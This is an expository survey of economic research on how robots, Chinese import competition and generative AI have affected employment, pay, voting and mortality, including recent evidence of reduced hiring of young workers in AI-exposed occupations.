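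Studies of firms show the same division more clearly. According to Restrepo, French manufacturers that used robots increased value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms, by 20% and employment by 10%, with no change in average pay. If such a firm began with value added of 100 and paid 43 of it in wages, it would finish with 120 and pay about 47. The remaining income, which covers profits and the cost of equipment, would rise from 57 to about 73. Its workers as a group would earn more but receive a smaller share of value added.

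Anders Humlum found a similar pattern in Denmark. Manufacturers that bought robots increased sales by 20% and employment by 10%, while their labour share fell by 10%. Within five years, the share of wages they paid to production workers, such as welders and assemblers, fell by 20%.

Humlum also modeled the whole Danish economy to estimate the effect on all workers. He estimated that robots had raised the average real wage by about 0.8% but lowered the real wages of production workers in manufacturing by more than 5%. Older production workers lost the most because they had less time to benefit from retraining, whereas younger ones could move into technical jobs. These estimates rely on assumptions about how easily workers change occupations.

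### Dutch workers whose employers automate

The Dutch evidence comes from tracking workers at particular firms and covers all kinds of automation, including software and robots. The Dutch statistical office has recorded firms' spending on automation services since 2000. Bessen and colleagues used data on about 5 million workers a year at some 36,000 firms to find years when a firm's spending jumped. They then compared workers who had been at those firms for at least three years with similar workers at firms that automated later.

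In the year of the jump, about 2% more of the incumbents left than in the comparison group. Over five years, the extra departures came to just under 13%. The average incumbent lost about 11% of a year's pay, or €3,800, in that time. The losses came from time without work, an average of 18 days. Daily wages did not fall for workers who stayed or for those who found other jobs.

That average includes people who lost no working time. If the 13% who left had borne the entire loss, each would have gone about 140 days without work. Workers aged 50 and over lost the most, mainly because they took longer to find another job. Some people retired early or became self-employed. The records do not show whether workers were dismissed or chose to leave.

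Dutch benefits replaced only about 13% of the lost income, even though unemployment insurance pays 75% of previous wages for the first two months and 70% after that. Caps on payments explain part of the gap, because higher earners receive a smaller share of their old pay.

Bessen and colleagues compared these losses with those from mass layoffs, which usually lower workers' wages permanently. Automation affected fewer workers at each firm, and they left more gradually. In any given year, about 9% of incumbents worked at a firm that automated heavily, and roughly 1% of incumbents left because of it. By comparison, about 4% of Dutch workers lost jobs each year because their employers were struggling. Firms that automated were usually growing faster than others, which may have helped them keep workers.

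### Why the results differ between countries

Dauth and colleagues deliberately copied the design of the American study, so method is not the main reason for the gap between Germany and the United States. The two studies cover different periods, however. When Dauth and colleagues ended their German comparison in 2007, as the American study did, the loss of factory jobs was less than a third as large and could have been due to chance. The Danish and Dutch results are for individual firms, and a fall in one firm's workforce does not show what happened to employment in the surrounding area.

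Unions and job protection probably explain part of the difference. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm, can agree to changes in pay or hours to prevent mass layoffs. Dismissing people is also expensive. *Adjusting to Robots*, a 2018 presentation by Dauth and colleagues, linked these costs to retraining inside firms.

To test the role of unions, they divided German districts by how many workers belonged to one in 1993. The figures show the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of the district's manufacturing jobs.

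| | More union members | Fewer union members |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents still at their original plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| All manufacturing jobs | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Employers in the more unionised districts kept twice as many additional incumbents as those in less unionised districts, and factory employment fell by only about a third as much. Dauth and colleagues conclude that strong protection for incumbents shifts the losses to young people, but their figures only partly support this. New entrants accounted for about half of the lost jobs in both kinds of district, and they lost fewer jobs where unions were stronger. The estimated difference between the two groups is imprecise, and unionised districts may have had other advantages, such as more successful firms.

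Training is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. About three-quarters of the German manufacturing workers in the study had completed an apprenticeship, which may have made it easier for employers to give them new tasks. The workers who changed tasks did not go back to university, so they must have learned their new work mostly on the job.

Unions and training do not explain the new service jobs, which were the biggest difference from the United States. Restrepo suggests that robot makers and the firms that install robots expanded in the exposed German regions. Exports may also have mattered, because Germany sells cars all over the world and robots helped its carmakers produce more, which increased their need for other firms' services. This would explain why only robots in car-making brought new service jobs. If so, a country without a strong export industry might not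 gain such jobs by copying Germany's works councils.

The Dutch case suggests that unemployment benefits protect workers less than staying with their employer does. The Netherlands has generous unemployment insurance, yet it replaced little of what incumbent workers lost. In Germany, workers avoided most of the loss if their employer kept them.

### Votes for the radical right

Robots also seem to have affected how people vote. In a 2021 study of 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig combined voter surveys with data on robot adoption. They used age, sex, education and region to predict what job each person would probably have had before robots spread. They then estimated how easily robots could do that job, and multiplied this by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country. They used predicted rather than current jobs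 because robots might already have displaced some voters from earlier ones.

People more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. Their support for the radical left also rose, but by much less. An earlier version of the research, using official election results, found that the radical right also gained in regions with more robots. More exposed people were less satisfied with their finances, their government and democracy. This dissatisfaction probably links robots to votes, although it could also have come from other changes in the same regions. Import competition has had similar political effects in some places.

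The method measures the risk facing people of a certain kind, not what happened to each voter. Some people who moved towards the radical right may never have lost a job, but may have feared losing one or watched their town decline.

### Deaths among working-age Americans

Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani studied deaths in the United States in *Death by Robots?* (2022). They made the same kind of comparison as Acemoglu and Restrepo, again using European adoption to isolate the effect of better robots. Between 1993 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. About 500 per 100,000 American men of that age died each year, so the increase for men was less than 2%.

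Suicides rose among middle-aged men, and drug overdoses rose among men of all working ages and among women in their twenties. The researchers attribute to automation about 12% of the rise in overdose deaths among working-age adults during the period.

Like the estimates for jobs, these are weakened by their heavy reliance on car-making areas. If addictive painkillers reached those areas early for reasons unrelated to robots, the method would attribute too many overdoses to robots. The researchers considered differences in the supply of prescription opioids, but they could not easily rule out every such difference. The link with lost work is still plausible, since the same areas had more people leaving the labour force and claiming disability benefits.

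The effect on middle-aged men's deaths from suicide and overdose was weaker in states with more generous unemployment benefits and more generous Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. It was stronger in states with lower minimum wages or "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers benefit from a union contract without paying towards its cost. This suggests that policy can reduce the harm, but the evidence is not conclusive because these states also differ in many other ways.

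## American factory towns and Chinese imports since 2000

Imports can affect workers in much the same way as automation. When American shops began buying furniture and toys from China, demand fell for the Americans who had made them, while shoppers across the country paid less. Economists have tracked the affected places and people for nearly two decades, in more detail than they have tracked the effects of most machines.

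Americans bought $26 billion of Chinese goods in 1991 and $330 billion in 2007, after adjusting for inflation. Imports grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American exports to China rose only from $10 billion to $57 billion over roughly the same period, so few factories gained new customers there.

### How to measure a town's exposure

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 American commuting zones by their exposure to Chinese imports. They divided the growth in imports of each product among the zones according to each zone's share of the American workers who made that product. For example, if imports of Chinese furniture rose by $10 billion, a zone with 2% of the country's furniture workers would be assigned $200 million. If the zone had 100,000 workers across all industries, furniture would add $2,000 per worker to its exposure.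 A zone's total exposure is the sum of these figures for 397 manufacturing industries.

In the median zone, imports grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s and $2,110 per worker between 2000 and 2007, both converted to a ten-year rate. Exposure depended more on what a zone's factories made than on manufacturing's share of local jobs, which explained less than a quarter of the differences between zones.

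A surge in American demand could raise both imports and factory jobs, hiding the harm that imports do. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the import growth they could predict from China's sales to eight other rich countries, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in Europe.

### Jobs and pay up to 2007

| Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker over a decade | Change |
|---|---|
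| Share of working-age people with a factory job | −0.60 points |
| Share with any job | −0.77 points |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly pay | −0.76% |

The working-age population hardly changed, so most people who lost work did not move away. The share of people with a job fell by 1.11 percentage points among those who had never been to college and by 0.42 points among everyone else. Pay fell in shops, construction and other work outside manufacturing, because former factory workers were competing for those jobs and customers had less to spend. Average factory pay did not measurably fall, perhaps because factories kept their most productive workers.

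About one in ten of those who lost work later received federal disability insurance. In the exposed zones, disability payments per person rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports.

Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition eliminated about 1.5 million American factory jobs between 1990 and 2007, accounting for 21% of the decline in manufacturing employment. They assumed that factories elsewhere in the country did not expand to offset the losses. This is plausible because the United States imported far more from China than it exported there, but they could not test it by comparing commuting zones.

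### Following people as well as places

The 2013 study compared places at different dates, so it could not show whether the people who lost jobs were the ones who later found them. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed the same individuals from 2000 to 2019. Its main source was a Census Bureau database built from the earnings reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. The database records the employer and earnings of nearly all private-sector employees in participating states.

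They used data from 43 states and linked each worker to census forms, household surveys and tax records, which gave age, sex, race, country of birth and, for some workers, education. This let them divide the change in a zone's employment exactly into people who arrived, left, changed industry, stopped work, reached working age or turned 65. The database leaves out the self-employed, so they look like people without jobs, but a check against tax returns showed that most people who disappeared from it were out of work.

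The estimates compare a zone of average exposure with one that was clearly more exposed than most, at one standard deviation above the average. For every 100,000 people of working age in 2000, the more exposed zone had 800 fewer factory jobs and 500 more jobs of other kinds than the average zone by 2010. By 2019 it had 1,400 fewer factory jobs and 3,500 more of other kinds, a net gain of about 2,100 jobs relative to the average zone, all of which came after 2010.

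| Where the extra jobs came from by 2019 | Jobs |
|---|---|
| People who were under 18 in 2000 | +1,680 |
| Adults who had no recorded job in 2000, including later immigrants | +1,040 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +290 |
| Fewer workers reaching 65 | +100 |
| More workers leaving employment | −420 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other zones | −580 |
| **Total** | **+2,110** |

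The table omits workers who moved from local factories into other local jobs, because these moves leave total employment unchanged. There were only about 200 of them, less than 6% of the growth in other work. More than half of the fall in factory employment came from fewer young people starting factory work. Victorian bootmaking had also shrunk mainly because fewer people entered the trade.

### Who took the new jobs

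Women accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net gain in jobs, and people with four-year degrees for more than nine-tenths. Almost all of the growth was among American-born Hispanics, with and without degrees, and foreign-born graduates, most of them Asian. American-born white and Black workers without degrees bore almost all the net losses. The two groups' losses were nearly equal, although white workers had held 69% of factory jobs in 2000 and Black workers 9%.

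More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, especially in doctors' offices, hospitals, nursing homes and schools. Most of the rest were in supermarkets, other shops and restaurants. Autor and colleagues suggest, as a possibility for future research, that former factory workers who stayed as they aged may have brought in federal pension and health-care money, which paid for local services.

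These jobs paid less than the ones they replaced. Measured against the pay of all American earners in 2000, 62% of the net gain in jobs was in the lowest third and only 6% in the highest. In 2000, 40% of factory workers without degrees had been in the highest third, compared with 23% of similarly educated workers elsewhere. Even after allowing for differences between workers, all of the net growth was in industries that pay below the average.

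### What became of the original factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed everyone who worked in a factory in 2000 and was still under 65. For every 1,000 such people, one standard deviation of extra exposure had these effects by 2019:

- 12 fewer had a factory job in the same zone
- 16 fewer had a job in another zone
- 25 more had a job outside manufacturing in the same zone

That leaves about three fewer in work, compared with close to ten in 2010. Employment among the original workers mostly recovered, but it took almost two decades. Their pay did not fully recover. Those who had started in the lower two-thirds of the pay scale were less likely to reach the top third, even if they were middle earners who stayed in factory work. The best-paid workers also lost jobs at first, but they had regained nearly all of them by 2019, mostly at high pay.

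Workers in these factory towns became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave places where work disappeared. This may be because they depended on relatives and friends, because housing had become cheap, or because the towns they might have moved to were losing factories too. The data do not show which of these mattered most.

### Why the town can recover when its workers do not

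In a hypothetical town, 7,000 of the 10,000 working-age people have jobs. Then 300 factory workers lose their jobs because of imports; 200 of them find lower-paid work in the same town and 100 never work again. Over the next fifteen years, the working-age population grows by 800 as young people grow up and immigrants arrive, and 500 of these newcomers find work in clinics, schools and restaurants. The town now has 7,400 jobs, 400 more than before. But the share of its working-age people who have jobs has fallen from 70% to about 68.5%, and all 300 displaced workers are worse off.

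Employment grew in the exposed zones, but the population grew faster, so the share of working-age people with a job was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2010 and still about one point lower in 2019. The 2019 figure is imprecise and could be due to chance.

The cause of the recovery is less certain than the cause of the losses. By 2019 the working-age population had grown about 5% more in the exposed zones, but only about 3% more after Autor and colleagues adjusted for each zone's growth rate before 1990. Some of the later growth would probably have happened without Chinese imports.

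Spending on a hard-hit place would reach newcomers as well as the original workers who stayed, while retraining and wage insurance are aimed at displaced workers.

### What the rest of the country gained

Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What are the Price Effects of Trade*, estimated that consumer prices fell by 1.91% for each percentage point of the market that Chinese goods gained. Most of the fall came from American producers, who cut their profit margins to compete. Jaravel and Sager estimated that consumers gained about $411,000 for every displaced job, or between $288,000 and $478,000 depending on the method. Prices fell most for the kinds of goods that poorer households buy. They conclude that it may be possible to compensate the people who lost out, so this change may well pass the compensation test. But a full test would have to subtract the part of the consumers' gain that was a loss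 to the owners of American firms.

Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2017), in *Slicing the Pie*, built a model in which workers differ and cannot move freely between industries, so groups tied to a shrinking industry lose. They found that trade with China raised average welfare, but some groups lost as much as five times the average gain. Giving extra weight to the losses of poorer groups reduced the overall gain only slightly.

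In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that changes in income differed between places far more than standard trade models predict. Even with generous estimates of what consumers saved, average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that the paper did not dispute that free trade raises national output.

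### Elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, examined congressional and presidential elections from 2000 to 2016. Majority-white districts exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, and exposed majority-minority districts became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost seats in both. In presidential elections, exposed counties moved towards the Republican candidate. Autor and colleagues call the evidence for this realignment "strong though not definitive" and find that the shift began before 2016. In western Europe, by contrast, the adoption of robots mostly helped the radical right.

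### Could something else explain the losses?

Automation, rather than Chinese imports, may have caused some of these job losses, which would complicate a comparison between trade and technology. If new machines weakened the same industries in every rich country, Chinese sales would have risen in all of them, and the estimates would wrongly count the resulting job losses as an effect of imports. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out, but the estimated effect of imports hardly changed when they accounted for each zone's share of routine jobs. Zones where Chinese imports later hit hard had also not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

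*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) explains that the method works best when many unrelated industries face import growth for reasons that have nothing to do with local American economies. The China estimates meet this condition better than the American estimates for robots, which rely heavily on car-making. Removing clothing, footwear and textiles reduced the effect on factory jobs from 0.60 to 0.51 points, and removing computers raised it to 0.68. *Shift-Share Designs* (2018) also found that other causes explained little of the difference in import growth between American industries after allowing for China's sales to other rich countries.

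A harder problem is that the comparison treats each zone as a separate economy. A factory closure may affect suppliers and customers in the next zone, and *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025) argues that such effects are likely. If less exposed neighbours lost jobs as a result, the gap between zones would understate the damage.

### How far the comparison with technology goes

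A factory that buys robots often grows, and can give its workers new tasks, as German carmakers did. Import competition closed many American factories, leaving no employer to retrain their workers. The losses were also concentrated in particular places and industries, whereas office software reached every city at about the same time. Both differences suggest that workers displaced by automation might fare better than those in these towns did.

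The effect of Chinese imports also depended on how much a country sold to China and whether its factories used Chinese parts. Germany and Switzerland sold much more to China and lost fewer factory jobs than the United States, and Japanese areas that used cheap Chinese parts gained jobs. When a country automates its own factories, the outcome doesn't depend on sales to a foreign customer in this way.

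The split between places and people also occurs outside trade. Dial telephones divided former operators from later generations in much the same way. Autor and colleagues also found that the decline of American coal mining since the 1980s had effects similar in kind, though not in size, to those of Chinese imports.

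## Generative AI since 2022

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to ordinary written requests. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Unlike the office software of the 1980s, it learns from enormous numbers of examples, so it can draft a letter, answer a customer's complaint or write a program without anyone spelling out the rules. It can therefore do some of the professional and office work that expanded while routine jobs declined.

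There was no sign of mass unemployment by 2026. The clearest change is that employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the jobs most exposed to AI, much as fewer young men entered English bootmaking while older ones kept working. Economists disagree about how much of this drop in hiring AI caused and whether AI is holding down pay.

### Millions of American pay records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

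Their main measure of exposure used ratings of how much a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could affect each task in the US government's catalogue of occupations. They combined these ratings by occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners.

Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, while every older age group grew, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

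By June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The difference barely shows in total employment because people of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample.

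### Employers stopped hiring before they started firing

Since 2022 both hiring and departures have slowed at these firms for workers of every age. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so dismissals do not explain the gap. The gap opened because firms cut hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations. Most existing workers kept their jobs, and the losses fell on people trying to enter these occupations.

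One exception is Hyman and colleagues' study of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found some evidence that employers were laying off exposed graduates more often.

A general hiring slowdown could produce part of the same pattern. Jobs exposed to AI are more likely to require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze hits that age group hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although this younger group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

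They also looked at how people use AI, drawing on an index of tasks people bring to the Claude chatbot, published by its maker, Anthropic. The index separates requests that hand over a task from requests for help with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. With more recent usage data, the difference was about 8 points. The link was much weaker for people in their late twenties and faded further with age. In occupations where people mostly asked for help, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster than elsewhere.

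The best evidence in the study that AI is involved is that only the jobs where people hand their tasks to a chatbot were hurt. There is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would hurt only those jobs. However, this evidence depends on how customers use one company's product.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but that link was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for how many workers had degrees. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that link remained after the same adjustment.

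### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. That effect is hardest to separate from the effect of education, because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. The table shows the change in employment in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed group, at firms in the data since 2018.

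| Age | Difference in growth, in percentage points | After allowing for the share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Controlling for education halves the gap for the youngest workers, and the remaining gap could just about be due to chance. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as lost schooling during the Covid-19 pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, so the larger figure is better. The payroll data are not enough to determine which figure to use.

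During the pandemic boom, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. The most exposed group has since lost about 30 points. The first 13 returned it to roughly its old position by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. If the decline were only a reversal of the boom, it should have ended by then, but it continued for more than three years.

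Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022 before ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. They think higher interest rates fit the timing better. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software firms. The better argument against the interest rate explanation is that rates stabilised and then fell while the gap kept growing. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded.

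Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior recruitment, since managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely meet. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and falling recruitment of junior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link. Nobody has yet shown which data source is more reliable for this question.

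The payroll sample may also not represent the country, because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, employment of young people grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the payroll data over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Part of the difference between the sources comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, and part may come from young people finding work at small firms outside the payroll sample.

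Together, these checks make it very likely that hiring of young people has weakened in office work exposed to AI in the United States. The 19% figure does not apply to the whole economy, and AI could account for anywhere from a small part of it to most of it.

### Other American counts

Official figures show changes in the same direction as the payroll results, but smaller. In a 2026 working paper for the Census Bureau, L. C. Tucker used government hiring records and found a similar pattern by age and industry, including fewer young people entering work. Tucker also found that interest rates explained little of this pattern. The records classify workers by industry, not occupation, so a hospital's programmers are grouped with its nurses.

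The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 18 occupations exposed to AI lost 0.2% of their jobs in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to PYMNTS's *Apollo Economist Says AI Affecting Wages More Than Employment*. Ordinary changes in demand can easily produce a gap of one percentage point in a year. Goldman Sachs economists found that job openings had declined faster in fields where AI could substitute for workers, The Next Web reported.

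However, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) concludes that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable. It reports that postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. It also reports that firms that bought AI systems for business increased their workforce by 10% within two years. Like the firms that bought robots, these firms may already have been growing, or may have taken customers from competitors.

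Several companies have blamed AI for the redundancies they announced, but SIEPR reports that economists and business leaders doubt some of these explanations. Diane Gherson, former head of human resources at IBM, suggested in The Next Web that such announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, because firms are quietly hiring fewer people into low-paid jobs with high turnover. She also said an accounting rule favours job cuts over retraining. A company can book severance pay as a one-off charge, which investors tend to discount, while retraining counts as an operating cost every quarter.

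### Denmark

Exposure is a measure of what AI could do to a job, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured who was using it. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and received answers from about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked each answer to official records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

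Chatbots were already common. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use one, and only 6% said their employer forbade it. Among workers whose employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and provided training, 93% had used one at work and 28% did so every day. Even when the employer did none of these, 41% of workers had tried one.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after November 2022. They found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large gains.

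Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut more jobs, hire fewer beginners or dismiss more people than workplaces that didn't. If AI had caused the fall, employment should have fallen more at the firms that adopted it.

Denmark's labour laws probably don't explain the difference from the United States, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss people at low cost. Danish workers also took up chatbots about as quickly as Americans.

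### France and Canada

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) reported on hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap, 20.8 points for this age group, is smaller among older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people.

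The fall in hiring does not necessarily mean 75,000 fewer jobs. The French researchers found that fewer people were also leaving permanent jobs, which left employers with fewer vacancies to fill. Total employment at firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. French employers, like American ones, seem to have hired fewer new people while keeping their existing staff.

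Employment in computer programming fell in both France and the United States over the two years to early 2026, while the industry's value added kept rising, according to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office. This pattern is consistent with generative AI making the industry more productive and displacing workers. But the industry had hired heavily during the pandemic, so part of the fall may be a correction.

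A Statistics Canada study published around the start of November 2026 also found that young people were having more trouble getting work, but it found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The French figures partly support this, since hiring of young people fell even in the occupations least exposed to AI. Something besides AI therefore seems to be making it harder for them to start work.

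### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results differ partly because some count everyone employed and others count new hires. Total employment changes slowly because it includes people hired in earlier years, but hiring can collapse within months. A study of total employment in exposed jobs can therefore find almost no change in the same country and year in which a study of young people's hiring finds a large fall.

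The studies also end at different dates. The Danish records stop in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. In the American payroll data, the gap widened between July 2025 and June 2026, a period in which AI systems improved greatly.

The hardest difference to resolve is whether to compare occupations or firms. Suppose two accounting firms each hired ten graduates a year. One adopts a chatbot and now hires six. The other has not adopted it but expects to, so it also hires six. AI has reduced hiring by eight graduates a year, yet comparing the two firms shows no effect. The result would be the same if higher interest rates had led both firms to cut back and the chatbot had made no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who compare occupations, mention anticipation as one reason to be wary of comparing firms. Firms that adopt AI are also a self-selected group, and researchers often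 measure adoption badly.

An American study of firms illustrates the last problem, because it reached the opposite conclusion from the Danish one. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. Junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment continued to grow, according to AI World. The study counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who uses chatbots, since anyone can use one without a specialist. Both findings could still be right about the firms they describe, because a firm that hires specialists may be rebuilding its work around AI, while a firm that merely encourages chatbots may have changed very little.

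The Danish result is still the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause up to 2024. The fall was equally large at firms that encouraged AI use and firms that did not, so explaining it requires either another cause or a good deal of anticipation of AI's effects. No comparable study covers 2025 or 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect because little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

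### Which workers are more exposed

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and employment in the payroll data fell more steeply for young women than for young men. Within the most exposed group of occupations, men do more technical work than women. Bookkeeping and office clerks, bank tellers and receptionists have high exposure, and many women without degrees moved into clerical work during the last century.

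Experience also seems to protect some workers better than others. The gap is concentrated among the youngest workers in occupations where most people have degrees, but extends to workers up to age 30 in occupations with few graduates. A receptionist with seven years of experience may therefore be less protected than a lawyer with the same amount, perhaps because her knowledge is easier to replace.

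Employment of young people in the most exposed group fell by about 21% in the American West and 13% in the Northeast, but by 7% to 9% in the South and Midwest. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, but those states also have many of the software firms that overhired during the pandemic.

### When chatbots helped beginners most

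Early experiments suggested that generative AI would narrow the gaps between workers. Researchers gave chatbots to some workers, including customer-support agents and professionals with writing tasks, and compared their work with that of similar workers without chatbots. Productivity rose substantially, and the least experienced workers gained most. A chatbot could pass on some of what the best workers knew. David Autor argued in 2024 that AI might in this way let people without long training do expert work.

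These results and the fall in junior hiring can both be true, because the experiments measure how much better people do jobs they already have, not how many people employers will want. If a chatbot lets one beginner do the work of two, a firm may hire twice as many beginners because the work costs less, or half as many because it has only so much work. It may also give the chatbot to an experienced employee and hire no beginners.

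Becoming more productive does not guarantee better pay. A chatbot that makes a novice nearly as good as an expert could lower the expert's pay, as computers lowered the pay of inventory clerks. So far there is little evidence of this, and the experienced workers in the American payroll data have kept their jobs and most of their pay.

Some Danish workers seem to have used chatbots to move up. Since November 2022, chatbot users have been more likely than others to change occupation, most often into IT support or office work, where employers do not require a particular qualification. Those who switched tended to move to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings, but they were too few to raise users' average pay. Ambitious people may also be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job, in which case some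 of these moves and pay gains would have happened without chatbots.

### Where the saved time goes

If AI saves a worker an hour, the worker could take the hour off, do more work for the same pay, or do more work for more pay. In Denmark, 85% of AI users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. (People could give more than one answer.) Most of the saved time therefore went to employers as additional work.

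Chatbots created some of the additional work. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% at workplaces with no policy on AI. Roughly 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35% checking the output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% fitting the tools into the workplace. Teachers reported now having to detect AI-written homework, and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had given them more work.

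These tasks count as new work, and they are early signs of the process that created jobs for engineers and machinists in the nineteenth century. But existing employees are doing them on top of their old jobs. The tasks haven't yet led to jobs for the graduates whom firms are no longer hiring, and the work of integrating the tools may shrink once they are in place.

Most workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study negotiate pay with their employer every year, so they had at least one chance to ask for more by the end of 2024. The study found no rise in pay from generative AI, even in occupations where individuals bargain for themselves. One possible reason is that workers gain no bargaining advantage from a tool that everyone can use.

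### Pay in exposed occupations

In the American payroll data, basic pay changed similarly over time in exposed and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real pay rose more slowly in exposed jobs at every age, but the difference was small compared with the change in employment. Starting pay for young people was not clearly linked to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are worth most in the highly paid exposed jobs.

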